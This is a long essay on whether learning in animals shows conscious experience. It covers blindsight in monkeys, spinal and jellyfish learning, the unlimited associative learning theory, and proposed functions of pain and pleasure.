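Brain damage can permanently remove awareness of part of the world. Monkeys show something like human blindsight. In the 1960s Lawrence Weiskrantz removed nearly all of the primary visual cortex of a monkey called Helen. Nicholas Humphrey then worked with her for about seven years. At first she seemed blind. He rewarded her for reaching for things and took her for walks outdoors, and eventually she could run around a room full of obstacles and pick up small pieces of food from the floor.

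Helen learned to use her remaining vision to get rewards. But she could not tell Humphrey whether she had any visual experience, so her behaviour alone cannot show that she learned without it. Fitch and colleagues describe a partial substitute for verbal report, in which researchers train monkeys to hold a button whenever they see a face. When the researchers then show a face to one eye and a house to the other, the monkey alternately holds and releases the button, much as people in this situation say that the face and the house alternate.

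Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig used a similar idea in 1995 with monkeys that lacked the primary visual cortex on one side. The monkeys could touch the position of a light in the affected half of their visual field almost perfectly. When they also had a panel to touch for "no light", they usually touched that panel instead. Human patients with blindsight similarly locate things they say they cannot see. The monkeys' choices are probably the best evidence that they had blindsight rather than poor but conscious vision, though this still relies on treating a trained movement as a report.

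The reward system can work with this kind of vision. In 2017 Norihiro Takakuwa and colleagues studied monkeys with the same kind of damage to the primary visual cortex. They showed the monkeys visual cues in the affected half of the visual field, then gave them juice. The monkeys learned to lick in anticipation, and their dopamine neurons responded to each cue according to the reward it predicted. Both responses weakened when the researchers inactivated the superior colliculus, a visual centre in the midbrain. If these monkeys were like human patients, they did not see the cues, but they could taste the juice and may have enjoyed it.

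### Learning in a spinal cord

James Grau and colleagues cut the spinal cords of rats high in the back, so that the lower cord could no longer exchange signals with the brain. They then shocked one hind leg of each rat whenever it hung down. Within about half an hour, the rats were keeping that leg raised for longer and so received fewer shocks. A second group received shocks at the same moments as the first, whatever the position of their own legs, and did not learn to keep the leg up. The change therefore depended on the relationship between the leg's position and the shock, not just on the shocks.

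Rats in the second group later failed to learn even when raising the leg would have prevented the shock. Chittka and colleagues group this with the helplessness of headless cockroaches. Antidepressants relieve helplessness in some intact insects, but the researchers doubt the drugs would do so here. If they are right, the similarity to despair is only partial.

This is the strongest evidence that an animal's nervous tissue can learn from the results of a movement without feeling. People with a complete spinal injury cannot feel a pinch or a burn below the injury, although many have pain that seems to come from there. Beyond the learning itself, there is little reason to believe that the disconnected cord has a small experience of its own that it cannot report. The learning was also very limited, since the cord learned only to hold one leg in a position that reduced shocks. Nobody has shown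 that it can learn about the value of an outcome, let alone pass the devaluation test.

### Worms, jellyfish and single cells

Some whole organisms learn with very little machinery. The nematode *C. elegans* normally moves towards salt concentrations at which it has found food, but avoids those at which it has gone hungry.

Jellyfish have no central brain. In 2023 Jan Bielecki, Anders Garm and colleagues put small Caribbean box jellyfish in a round tank with grey and white stripes on the wall. The grey stripes resembled distant mangrove roots, so the jellyfish kept bumping into them. After seven and a half minutes, they hit the wall about half as often. The researchers then removed one of the structures that carry the eyes, showed it moving grey bars and gave it weak electrical pulses in place of bumps. The isolated structure began to produce the signals that make a jellyfish turn away, so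 a part of the animal could learn by itself, as with the spinal cord.

The evidence is weaker for single cells. In the 1950s Beatrice Gelber repeatedly lowered a wire coated with bacteria into a dish of paramecia, single-celled organisms that eat bacteria. Later, more paramecia gathered around a clean wire in that dish than in dishes without this training. Donald Jensen objected that the coated wire had left bacteria behind, and that paramecia gather wherever there is food. In 2021 Samuel Gershman and colleagues argued that psychologists had dismissed Gelber's work too quickly, but her experiments have not settled whether single cells can learn from reward.

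We could take learning in these cases as evidence of experience and conclude that jellyfish feel something, or take the simplicity of jellyfish as evidence that such learning needs no feeling. Even Chittka and colleagues think that basic associative learning falls well short of showing experience. The Swiss psychiatrist Auguste Forel said the same in 1902 about memory in ants and bees. That seems right, but it only removes one argument for experience in jellyfish and does not show that experience is absent. Jellyfish also can't give us the kind of evidence about experience that a person gives by reporting that they saw nothing.

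### Defensive responses and felt fear

When a rat is in danger, it freezes or runs, and its heart rate rises. In *What the functions of consciousness are depends on what one thinks consciousness is*, LeDoux (2025) argues that one set of brain circuits controls these defensive responses without consciousness while other circuits produce the feeling of fear in parallel, so the feeling does not make the rat freeze. He also counts habit learning and threat learning, which depends on the amygdala, among the kinds of learning that work without consciousness.

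LeDoux argues that freezing cannot show that a rat feels fear, because freezing does not depend on the feeling, though he does not deny that rats may feel "rat fear". He applies the same argument to animals that tend an injury. In his view, studying experience through behaviour requires behaviour that depends on conscious control, which we can identify in people by asking them. He therefore regards verbal report as the best measure, though he does not think that an animal needs language to be conscious. He also notes that Thorndike originally thought that felt pleasure and pain strengthen habits, but later gave up this idea.

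This separation shows how an animal could learn to avoid danger whether or not it feels afraid. It also removes an inconsistency that Chittka and colleagues complain about. Researchers often call it fear when a rat learns that a tone predicts a shock, but "just" conditioning when a fly does something similar. On LeDoux's view, the learning isn't evidence of fear in either animal.

The argument is less secure as a claim about where feeling arises. LeDoux thinks that even the most basic experience depends on the cortex re-representing activity from deeper regions, but Jaak Panksepp and Marie Vandekerckhove argued that the deeper regions are enough. If they were right, the circuits that make a rat freeze might also contribute to its fear. People's reports cannot easily settle this, because people could not report a feeling that never reached the brain regions needed for report.

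### Does conscious perception make some learning easier?

The philosopher Jonathan Birch has proposed a way of studying consciousness in animals without first deciding which theory of consciousness is true. According to his facilitation hypothesis, a cluster of abilities is easier to exercise when an animal perceives something consciously than when it perceives it unconsciously. His candidates include trace conditioning, rapid reversal learning (switching when the reward moves from one cue to another) and learning that connects different senses. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka make a stronger claim for unlimited associative learning, which they propose as the sign that a lineage has become conscious.

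Birch suggests looking for the same cluster in other animals. If a bee can do all of these things with a clearly visible colour, researchers could then mask the colour. If the bee lost these abilities together but could still learn a simple association with the colour, this would suggest that bees, like people, have two ways of perceiving. If the abilities disappeared one by one, or if simple learning disappeared too, the evidence for this would be weaker.

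The proposal fits much of the evidence. It is consistent with jellyfish and spinal cords learning simple things without experience, and it explains why people do so badly with masked symbols when they have to choose an action. But the cluster has to be identified from research on people, and it is now doubtful that trace conditioning belongs in it. Masking also weakens the signal, which would impair difficult kinds of learning more than easy ones even if consciousness played no part in learning. An experiment could control for this by comparing a masked colour with a faint, unmasked one that the bee detects equally well. Even then, masking might be removing access rather than experience, and LeDoux points out that thinking is not always conscious either.

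Strengthening or weakening a single response, as in the rat's spinal cord, almost certainly needs no experience. Learning a simple association between two events probably doesn't either, because it requires so little machinery, although people who learn one are often aware of the connection. Researchers still dispute whether trace conditioning needs experience. They also dispute whether learning which action suits which cue needs it, though the best human experiments suggest that a person must consciously perceive the cue. None of these experiments gave people a reward they could not feel, so it is still unknown whether a human brain could learn such choices from an unfelt reward.

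## Does one kind of learning mark the beginning of experience?

Even if simple learning can happen without experience, a more open-ended kind might require it. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have spent two decades developing this idea, most fully in their book *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019). They argue that only conscious animals could have evolved an ability they call unlimited associative learning. If they are right, biologists could study how animals learn to find out which ones are conscious and roughly when consciousness first appeared.

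### A method from research on the origin of life

Ginsburg and Jablonka took their method from Tibor Gánti, a Hungarian chemist who studied the origin of life. Biologists do not agree on what life is, but largely agree on a list of capacities that would together be enough to make something alive. *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* (Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2020) lists these as maintaining a boundary, metabolism, stability, storing information, regulating internal conditions, growth, reproduction and death.

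Gánti looked for a single capacity that requires all of these. He proposed unlimited heredity, the capacity to produce lineages that vary in an open-ended way. Living things on Earth have it because of DNA. A long self-copying molecule would not last in a loose chemical soup, because it needs a metabolism to keep it going and a membrane to hold everything together. Someone who found unlimited heredity on another planet could therefore conclude that life had arisen there, without first settling what life is.

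A capacity of this kind is called a transition marker because its presence shows that everything needed for a new mode of being, such as life or consciousness, is in place. Birch and colleagues argue that unlimited heredity could not have arisen without life, even if some things that now have it are not alive. Viruses are an apparent counterexample because they have unlimited heredity but no metabolism of their own. But they can copy themselves only inside living hosts, so a world containing only viruses is impossible.

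A useful marker of consciousness has to be something that many animals might have. Human language, for example, would be a valid marker, but it would show only that consciousness is at least as old as modern humans, which nobody doubts. An animal that has the marker is conscious, but one without it may be conscious too.

### The eight features

Gánti's list has a counterpart for consciousness, a set of eight features. Birch and colleagues think most researchers would accept that a living organism with all eight has experience. They also argue that unlimited associative learning needs at least a basic form of each.

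| Feature | What it means | Why the learning needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Global accessibility | Information from perception, memory and evaluation comes together and goes back out to many systems | To combine information from several senses |
| Binding and differentiation | The animal perceives a blue box, rather than blueness and boxness separately | To form a compound stimulus |
| Selective attention | Some stimuli stand out and others recede | To pick the stimulus out from its background |
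| Intentionality | Internal states represent the world and the body | To store what goes with what |
| Integration over time | Perception and memory span more than an instant | To learn chains of events |
| An evaluative system | The animal registers things as good or bad for it | To learn from reward and punishment |
| Agency and embodiment | The animal selects actions and carries them out with a body | To learn what its actions bring about |
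| A distinction between self and other | The animal tells the effects of its own movements from other events | To avoid confusing the two when it learns |

Birch and colleagues claim that the eight features are together enough for experience in living organisms, given the actual laws of nature, so an imaginary creature that had all eight and felt nothing would not refute them. They do not claim that any of the features is necessary. In an earlier paper, *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning*, Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2016) called a similar list individually necessary as well as jointly sufficient. Dropping the claim of necessity made the list easier to accept, since even someone who thinks all matter has experience can agree that these features are enough.

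### The five learning abilities

Associative learning is learning that one stimulus goes with another, or that an action goes with an outcome. It is "unlimited" when an animal could never form all the associations open to it in a realistic lifetime. Birch and colleagues define it by five abilities:

- Learning about compound stimuli. The animal learns about a pattern as a whole. For example, it might learn that a light alone and a tone alone each mean danger, while the two together mean food. It could not get this right by adding up its responses to the parts. Honey bees can learn about compound visual patterns.
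- Learning about novel stimuli. The stimulus triggers no reflex and has no earlier association with reward. Fruit flies can learn about visual patterns that are new to them, whereas the sea slug *Aplysia* seems only to strengthen or weaken links between stimuli that already trigger its reflexes.
- Second-order conditioning. Once a honey bee has learned that one odour means sugar, it can learn that a second odour goes with the first. Repeating this step could build long chains.
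- Trace conditioning. Goldfish can do this, but the evidence in bees is less certain because an odour may linger into the gap between the two events.
- Quick revaluation. The animal adjusts when an outcome becomes better or worse, as rats can in the devaluation test.

The first three abilities made up the whole definition in 2016. Birch and colleagues admit that none of the five logically implies another, but they think the abilities depend on each other in natural conditions. Suppose a bird sees part of a snake behind some leaves. To recognise the snake, the bird has to associate the visible part with the whole pattern. If it has already learned that the whole snake is dangerous, associating other things with the visible part amounts to second-order conditioning. The bird also has to hold one pattern in memory while it examines another, and it has to revalue a good feeding place when a snake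 moves in.

In *The learning-consciousness connection*, a reply to their critics, Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2021) also sketched how the brain might be organised to support this kind of learning. Systems for sensing, movement, memory and evaluation each exchange signals with a central association unit. The sketch closely resembles the global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely.

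### Which animals, and since when?

Ginsburg and Jablonka conclude that most vertebrates, some arthropods (including bees and fruit flies) and the coleoid cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) have this kind of learning. They tentatively think nematodes, segmented worms and sea slugs lack it. There is no good evidence that plants have even simple associative learning, since the one study that reported it, in peas, did not replicate.

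The evidence for this distribution is patchy. Birch (2019), reviewing the 2019 book in *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, pointed out that nobody had tested honey bees for second-order conditioning with novel, compound stimuli. The book relied partly on proxies such as navigation and number learning, whose relation to the five abilities is unclear. In their 2020 paper, Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka say that researchers had always studied the abilities separately, even in rats. Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025) nevertheless write in *Consciousness* that their survey found unlimited associative learning in all tested vertebrates, which is a stronger claim than separate tests can support.

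They date the origin of consciousness from fossilised brains, which suggest that the structures needed for this learning appeared in vertebrates and arthropods during the Cambrian period, about 540 to 485 million years ago. Coleoid cephalopods appeared roughly 250 million years later, under pressure from predatory fish. Consciousness would then have evolved three times, or twice if vertebrates and arthropods inherited it from a common ancestor. But the date depends on inferring from the shape of a fossilised brain how the animal learned, then that it had the eight features, and then that it felt anything.

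Ginsburg and Jablonka also think that learning helped cause the Cambrian explosion, the rapid appearance of most major animal groups. Animals that learned could exploit new foods, hunt better and escape more often, and other species had to adapt to them. Birch and colleagues concede that nobody can test this idea experimentally. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith suggested that controlling fast movement from moment to moment may have mattered more than learning, and Birch and colleagues accept that he could be right.

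Part of this account may be easier to test. An animal that reacts to partial patterns will have many false alarms, which cause harmful stress. Birch and colleagues therefore expect active forgetting and limits on the stress response to have evolved alongside the new kind of learning. If so, changes in the gene networks behind these traits should be correlated across species.

### The predictions and the evidence so far

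The main predictions about learning and experience are these:

- The five abilities should tend to develop together in an individual and occur together in a species. Brain damage that impairs one should impair others to some extent.
- People should be unable to perform this kind of learning on stimuli that they do not consciously perceive, because of masking or blindsight, though they may still learn simpler things.
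- Whatever brain activity accompanies the experience of a stimulus should also accompany its availability for this kind of learning.
- Animals with the ability should lose it under conditions like those that mask a stimulus for people, while keeping simpler forms of learning.

In their 2021 reply, Birch and colleagues count people's failure to learn from masked symbols as support for their theory. They also cite an experiment by Eoin Travers and colleagues in which people needed awareness to learn quickly when the relevance of visual cues changed. But the masking results don't fit the theory neatly, because the 2020 paper allowed that simple associations between actions and rewards might survive masking, and in the stricter experiments they did not. Unless the masks let too little information through, consciousness may be necessary for something much simpler than unlimited associative learning,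 and so could be older than the theory's Cambrian date.

Other experiments also found learning without awareness. Birch describes one in which pictures, including some of wallabies, were shown too briefly to see and were followed by electric shocks. People learned to sweat at the pictures. In another, people connected an unseen picture of a profession with a spoken name they were not aware of hearing. Both kinds of stimulus were compound and new. Bronfman and colleagues cite an older, conflicting result, in which masked angry faces produced learning but masked flowers and mushrooms did not. None of these experiments tested second-order conditioning. When Birch wrote his review, he knew of no attempt to find it with stimuli that people could not consciously perceive, so the central prediction was still untested.

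Two predictions by Birch and colleagues are also in tension. They expect experience of a stimulus and its availability for unlimited associative learning to "come and go together". They also expect damage to the hippocampus, which impairs trace conditioning, to impair the other abilities. But people with such damage can report hearing a tone, so they seem to experience a stimulus that they cannot fully use for this kind of learning. This does not refute the theory, which treats the learning as a sign of experience but does not treat its absence as a sign that experience is missing. The first prediction should, however, be weakened to say only that learning of this kind about a stimulus requires experience of it.

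### Is the list a theory or a survey of opinion?

The argument works only if the eight features are enough for experience. In *The Extra Ingredient*, Brown, LeDoux and Rosenthal object that Birch and colleagues give no reason to believe this beyond the expectation that many theorists will agree, since the list takes a favourite feature from each of several rival theories. Each feature also seems to occur without consciousness. People can pay attention to objects they do not consciously see, the cerebellum integrates movements over time, and an immune response distinguishes self from other.

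Showing that each of the eight features can occur unconsciously does not show that all eight can occur together unconsciously. Brown and colleagues admit this, but they see no reason why a collection of largely unrelated features should produce experience. The sketch of a shared brain organisation answers this objection by making the features seem more connected. It explains how they work together to produce learning, but it doesn't explain why the result is felt.

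Brown and colleagues think experience also requires an animal to be aware of its own mental states. A person who perceives something subliminally is unaware of perceiving it, so they conclude that a conscious state must be one the person is aware of being in. Birch and colleagues reply with a dilemma about someone who sees a blue sky but has the thought that they are seeing a red one. If their experience is of blue, the thought does not determine what the experience is like, and it is unclear why the thought is needed. If the experience is of red, thoughts would have to be as detailed as experience, yet people can see far more shades than they have concepts for. This is a good objection to some versions of the view, but it does not show that the eight features are enough for experience.

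Christopher Masciari and Peter Carruthers raise a more damaging problem. People have all eight features and are conscious, but nobody knows how simple each feature can become before experience disappears. Birch and colleagues reply that people who have lost language can later report having been conscious without it, and that some conscious people have no mental imagery. They argue that taking away such extras leaves the minimal organisation in their sketch. But a person without language or imagery still has a human brain with rich versions of the other features, so we can't tell from these cases whether a bee's versions would be enough.

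Irvine (2021), in *Assessing unlimited associative learning as a transition marker*, questions whether the marker adds much to the list. Learning about compound stimuli largely tests binding, trace conditioning tests integration over time, and learning from reward tests for an evaluative system. She thinks an animal's ability to represent its own body moving through space and to direct its actions towards goals would be a better marker for agency and the distinction between self and other. Even so, she considers the proposal productive because scientists already know how to test many species for different kinds of learning. That seems fair, since the five abilities are a useful set of tests whether or not they amount to a single marker.

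Chittka and colleagues mention the theory only briefly. Ginsburg and Jablonka share their doubts about basic associative learning, which is why they require the unlimited form, so those doubts do not count against the theory. The two groups differ instead in method, because Chittka and colleagues do not think any single ability demonstrates consciousness and would rather combine many kinds of evidence, ideally from the same species.

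### Marking, causing and constituting

Ginsburg and Jablonka make several claims connecting learning with consciousness, and these need different evidence. One is that unlimited associative learning marks consciousness, meaning that any animal with this ability has experience. Another is that selection for better learning drove the evolution of conscious brains. This historical claim could be false even if the marker is reliable, since selection might have favoured the same brain systems because they helped control movement.

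The strongest claim is that the processes behind the eight features constitute experience, much as the chemical processes in a cell constitute life. On this view, the working brain system has experience whether or not it is learning. Jablonka and Ginsburg say that newborn babies are conscious because they inherit such a system, although they have not yet built up the memories needed to show unlimited associative learning. Similarly, a person can feel a knee-jerk reflex when signals from it reach the brain, even though the reflex does not require feeling. Jablonka and Ginsburg acknowledge "some gap" between a description of such a system and experience itself, and Bronfman and colleagues say that they have not solved the hard problem. The claim that these processes constitute experience therefore goes well beyond what the learning experiments could establish.

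Walter Veit and Louis Irwin consider the marker too demanding, because a simpler ability to evaluate things through feeling might be enough for experience. Jablonka and Ginsburg reply that evaluating things through feeling requires the whole set of abilities. Nicholas Humphrey, who worked with the monkey Helen, thinks the marker is not demanding enough. He would expect it to identify something like access consciousness, and experience to have evolved later, in some birds and mammals.

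Jablonka and Ginsburg answer Humphrey by saying that unlimited associative learning already involves the sense of self that his theory requires. This is not very convincing. They say in *Living and Experiencing* that all organisms make some distinction between stimuli they cause and stimuli from the world, and that this alone does not involve feeling. They need to show why a more elaborate version of the distinction would be felt.

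### Machines that might pass

A machine might learn in an open-ended way while having few of the eight features. Birch and colleagues accept this and treat such machines as they treat viruses. People, who evolved as conscious animals, would have designed the machine, so its ability would derive from theirs. Its existence therefore would not show that unlimited associative learning could first arise in a world without experience. Bronfman and colleagues had already limited the claim to organisms that evolved, and Jablonka and Ginsburg remark that learning machines are fairly easy to build but no sentient machines exist.

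Chittka and colleagues give a similar answer to people who dismiss signs of consciousness in insects because a robot could show them too. Engineers can build a machine that recognises faces, but we learn nothing from this about how human brains do it, or whether people do it without experiencing the faces.

The reply about machines protects the marker, but if a machine can have the learning without the features, then the learning does not strictly require them. The argument then depends on the claim that natural selection could produce this kind of learning only by way of the features. Birch and colleagues assume this too. They accept that a network in which signals travel in only one direction could in theory perform the learning, but see no reason to think that one could realistically have evolved. They may be right, but the learning may have evolved independently in three groups with very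 different brains, and one of them could have evolved it without the features. Biologists would have to check that each group has the features.

### Mental selection

In 2025 Jablonka and Ginsburg extended the theory to the effects of conscious animals on other species. They call the process mental selection, by which they mean selection by animals that choose according to what they consciously perceive and feel. They regard it as a distinct category between ordinary natural selection and the deliberate breeding of plants and animals by people.

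Many of their examples involve elaborate signals. The giant prickly stick insect looks like an ant when it hatches in an ants' nest and like crumpled leaves as an adult. The mimic octopus can imitate at least 13 other animals, including flounders and sea snakes. A male peacock spider raises brightly coloured flaps, waves a pair of legs and vibrates in front of a female, who may eat him if the display does not attract her. Some orchids resemble female bees closely enough to attract males, which then pollinate them. By contrast, flowers that rely only on wind have no bright colours or scent.

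Jablonka and Ginsburg argue that such patterns could evolve only because other animals could perceive, compare and evaluate them. On their view, the bees that shaped the orchid's evolution must have been conscious, though the orchid need not be. They also suggest that complex signals on another planet could be evidence of conscious life there, past or present.

The first step of this argument is sound, because predators that could not tell a leaf from a poor imitation would not favour better imitations. But the stick insect's camouflage depends on which insects predators eat, and that depends on what predators can detect and how they respond. If a predator could make the same distinctions without experience, the same camouflage would evolve. The predators in Kanagawa and Doya's simulation presumably felt nothing, yet their presence affected whether prey evolved fear or a tendency to form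 groups. Those predators had simple senses, however, so the simulation does not show that unconscious animals could produce something as intricate as a bee orchid.

Jablonka and Ginsburg acknowledge that their argument depends on their theory of consciousness. Someone who already accepts that only conscious animals evolved unlimited associative learning has a reason to think conscious bees shaped the orchid. For anyone else, the orchid shows that male bees respond more to some flowers than to others, but not whether they feel any attraction.

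## What could feeling add to an organism that already learns from reward?

A self-driving car can learn to avoid danger without feeling pain if its reward function penalises danger. Kolodny, Moyal and Edelman (2021), in *A possible evolutionary function of phenomenal conscious experience of pain*, use this example to challenge a common explanation of pain, that suffering from an injury makes an animal try harder to avoid the next one. A reward signal can drive avoidance directly, which leaves open what the feeling of pain adds.

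Kolodny and colleagues go through the usual suggestions for what feeling could add. Pulling a hand away from a thorn takes only a reflex, and avoiding thorns in future takes a stored negative value. Working out which action led to the thorn is credit assignment, which an actor-critic learner does with numbers. All of these tasks involve handling information, and none obviously requires the organism to feel pain.

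Newen and Montemayor (2025), in *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles*, accept that an animal could react to danger without consciousness, but think that pain brings further benefits. Someone whose burnt hand keeps hurting protects it while it heals. Pain also responds to new kinds of injury, and a single painful event can be enough for lasting learning. But a signal that stayed on until the skin healed would also protect the hand, whether or not anyone felt it.

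One way to test a proposed use of feeling, meaning experience that feels good or bad, is to describe the mechanism, imagine it without the feeling, and ask whether it would still do the job. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, whom Nicholas Humphrey quotes in *Phenomenal consciousness* (2025), thought that as far as anybody knows, our minds could do everything they do just as well without consciousness.

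The removal test can't show that feeling is useless. *The evolutionary function of conscious information processing is revealed by its task-dependency* points out that the function of a fish's fins is to move it through water, even though many animals swim without fins. Similarly, feeling might do a job in animals that something else could have done, in which case epiphenomenalism would still be false. We can watch a fin push against the water, but it is much harder to show that a feeling has any effect beyond those of the brain activity that comes with it.

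### Pain as the price of control

Kolodny and colleagues base their own answer on the theory of honest signalling. A peahen can trust a peacock's tail as a sign of quality because it is a burden that a weak male could not bear. Begging uses a chick's energy, which helps to keep its calls an honest sign of how much it needs food. The biologist Amotz Zahavi argued that signals inside a body need similar checks, since errors can occur even when the sender and receiver have the same interests.

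In the model, the brain contains many actors, each of which promotes a plan for a certain kind of situation. Each actor has a confidence account, which is separate from the record of the rewards it has earned. The accounts help to settle which actor controls behaviour:

1. In a harmful situation, an actor has to pay a cost up front to bid for control. The cost is the same for every actor.
2. Actors with large balances can afford this more easily, so they are more likely to win.
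3. The winning actor carries out its plan.
4. If the plan works, the actor's balance goes up. If it fails, the actor pays a fine.

On this view, pain is the payment of the cost. One example from Kolodny and colleagues is someone reaching through brambles for blackberries. They give no equations, but invented numbers can illustrate the idea. Suppose the plan to keep reaching has a balance of 10 and each scratch deducts 4. The balance covers two scratches but not a third. If the person gets the berries after two scratches and they are delicious, the balance might rise from 2 to 14, enough for three scratches next time. If the berries are sour, the person may not put up with even one scratch next time.

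Kolodny and colleagues suggest that the actors are loops of brain tissue running from the cortex through the basal ganglia and thalamus and back. The basal ganglia are deep structures that help select actions. Anatomists have identified about 50 separate regions along these loops in the mouse, so the loops may support many competing plans.

The mechanism fails the removal test, because a system can subtract 4 from 10 without feeling pain. Kolodny and colleagues reply that pain is the subtraction itself, relying on a separate theory that experience is identical to certain patterns in how a system's state changes over time. They admit that this arrangement may work no better than wiring the critic to suppress whichever actor caused the trouble. It may have evolved by accident and then been hard to escape, much as a chick cannot stop begging without losing food to siblings that still beg.

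Their argument also has an internal problem. They deny that the special function of pain is motivation, aversion or credit assignment, because these are all informational. But a confidence balance is information too, since it records how much trust a plan has earned. The model may still be right about how brains decide when to persist, but it doesn't identify anything feeling does that information could not.

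### A common currency

An animal that is hungry, thirsty and cold has to compare needs that have little in common. In the early 1990s the physiologist Michel Cabanac proposed that pleasure serves as a common currency. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* defines this currency as a single continuous scale that represents how much better one option is than another. An animal could also choose without one, by following fixed rules, repeating what it has done most often, or ranking its options without measuring how much they differ.

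*Levels of Valence* describes two of Cabanac's experiments with people. In one, people walking on a treadmill rated how uncomfortable their chest and legs felt. When they could later adjust the speed or slope, their choices reflected the sum of the two ratings. In the other, the sum of the pain and the money on offer accounted for how long people held a painful position.

Rats also weigh discomfort against reward. *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?* (Brown and Birch, 2025) reviews experiments in which thirsty rats had to go through a tunnel to drink. The rats drank more when the tunnel was warmer and when the drink was sweeter. Both effects were gradual, and the researchers could predict how much a rat would drink at a new combination of temperature and sweetness. Cabanac concluded that the cold felt bad, the sweetness felt good, and the rats continued as long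 as the experience was good on balance.

Brown and Birch call a choice of this kind a motivational trade-off. The best-known examples in invertebrates come from Robert Elwood's work on hermit crabs, which live in empty snail shells and prefer some kinds to others. *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* describes how he and Mirjam Appel gave crabs small electric shocks inside their shells, slowly raising the voltage. The crabs first flinched at about the same voltage in preferred and less preferred shells, as one would expect of a reflex, but they abandoned the less preferred shells at a lower voltage. In a second experiment, every crab got ten shocks of the same strength, 20 seconds apart, and more of them left the less preferred shells. *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods* adds that crabs were less likely to leave when the water smelled of a predator.

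For 24 hours after a shock, hermit crabs were more willing to investigate and choose other shells. According to *Changing priorities about protective shelters*, crustaceans that are shocked inside a shelter later avoid that shelter but not dark places in general.

Bumblebees make similar choices. Matilda Gibbons and colleagues let bees choose between a feeder on an unpleasantly hot surface and one at room temperature. When both offered the same sugar solution, nearly all the bees chose the cooler feeder, but most accepted the heat for a much sweeter reward. The bees landed in the same pattern in a follow-up test with empty feeders, so they must have relied on memory, though the test included only ten bees.

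### The same trade-off with three neurons

The nematode *C. elegans* makes trade-offs too, and biologists know a good deal about how it makes them. Researchers put a harmful barrier of copper or concentrated fructose between the worm and diacetyl, an odour that usually signals food. The worm is more likely to cross if the odour is stronger, if the barrier is weaker, or if it hasn't eaten for a few hours.

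One pair of neurons detects the diacetyl and favours moving forward, while another detects the fructose and favours turning back. In some cases the whole decision needs only three neurons, two that sense the chemicals and one that adds up their signals. Hunger makes moving forward more likely by suppressing a feedback loop that otherwise strengthens the fructose signal. Nothing in this circuit seems to represent food, a barrier or the worm's own condition.

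Brown and Birch conclude that the strength of a trade-off as evidence for feeling depends on the mechanism behind it. They do not conclude that the worm feels nothing. A hermit crab assesses a shell's size, weight, fit and colour by sight, touch or memory, and allows for the predators it is likely to meet. A bee remembers which place was hot and which was sweet. The crab's and bee's trade-offs are better evidence than the worm's, though Brown and Birch consider them far from conclusive.

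Feeling is easy to remove from a common currency. Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic learner already combines several bodily needs into one number, its distance from the set points, and chooses accordingly. Brown and Birch list seven ways in which an animal might make trade-offs:

- Four involve feeling. The animal might deliberate consciously, several feelings might compete directly, one feeling might capture the animal's attention, or the animal might follow habits that it learned from felt rewards.
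- Three do not. Unfelt states might suppress each other, the animal might follow habits that it learned from an unfelt reward signal, or it might follow an inherited rule. Some parasitic wasps seem to use such a rule to decide when to stop laying eggs in one patch and look for another.

Pain may even make trade-offs harder. In an earlier commentary, Simon Brown argued that pain captures attention and so keeps an animal from considering its other needs. Experiments give this some support. Pain makes people worse at simple tasks such as telling high tones from low ones, and people in pain take more risks and put more weight on immediate rewards. Someone deciding whether to have an operation would probably think more clearly if they felt no pain and knew about the problem only from a scan.

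Brown and Birch answer that being driven by feelings may be an older way of deciding that works without clear thinking. As the cold gets worse, the pain pulls the animal harder away from the sugar. This is plausible for animals that cannot deliberate, but it changes Cabanac's proposal, because a feeling that drives out competing feelings works more like an alarm than a currency.

### Several values and a point of view

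Klein and Barron (2025), in *Phenomenal interface theory*, doubt that an animal can reduce its needs to one scale in any simple way. A foraging bee has to find nectar and pollen, save energy and avoid predators, and the importance of each depends on her own state and her colony's. Klein and Barron think her brain estimates several values for each action, one for each objective.

Separate values might matter, for example, when a bee can make one more trip before dark and its colony needs at least 3 units each of nectar and pollen.

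| Destination | Nectar | Pollen | Sum with equal weights (0.5 each) | Smaller of the two amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar patch | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Pollen patch | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Mixed patch | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Only the mixed patch meets both needs, but no weighted sum will select it. If the weights add up to 1, the mixed patch always scores 4, while the patch of whichever food has more weight scores above 5. A bee that kept the two amounts separate could apply a better rule, such as choosing the patch where the smaller amount is largest.

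Klein and Barron propose that a "phenomenal interface" in the brain produces these separate values. It combines what the animal senses, the state of its body, what it has learned about value and how it is moving. From these it produces a set of possible actions, each with its own list of expected values. Other processes then choose among the actions, but the theory doesn't specify how. Fitch and colleagues say the interface provides a common currency, which is a little misleading because Klein and Barron argue for a common framework and against simply converting the values to one number.

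Movement disrupts an animal's senses. When a bee turns, the whole scene sweeps across her eyes, and a gust of wind can have the same effect. An insect's brain can use a copy of its own motor command to predict the sweep caused by a turn and cancel it out, leaving movement in the outside world. Klein and Barron argue that an animal that does this consistently has a simple point of view, because its information is organised around its own location, with things near or far and to one side or the other. The animal doesn't need any concept of itself to do this. A worm following a chemical trail hardly needs to correct for its own movement, but an eye that forms images would be useless without that correction.

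In insects, Klein and Barron locate the interface in two connected regions:

- The central complex corrects for the insect's movement and keeps it on course towards a goal. It can maintain a heading even when the insect temporarily loses sight of the landmark it was using.
- The mushroom bodies store what the insect has learned about the value of things, and they adjust this to its present state. In fruit flies, for example, they make food-related stimuli attractive only when the fly is hungry.

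Together these regions influence whether the insect turns towards an object or away from it. Klein and Barron think that structures beneath the cortex play a similar part in vertebrates, including people.

They acknowledge that they assume activity in certain kinds of brain structure is enough for experience, and then try to describe what those structures do. They see support for the theory in the way the processing resembles experience, since it presents a world that matters to the animal and that the animal perceives from a particular place. They do not claim to derive experience from computation or to solve the hard problem.

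Klein and Barron compare their strategy to that of the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan, who proposed that some genes tend to be inherited together because they lie close together on a chromosome. He didn't need to know how chromosomes carry heredity to propose this. The comparison is a fair defence of starting from an assumption, but Morgan could test his by breeding flies and counting their offspring, and nobody has a comparable way to test an assumption about experience.

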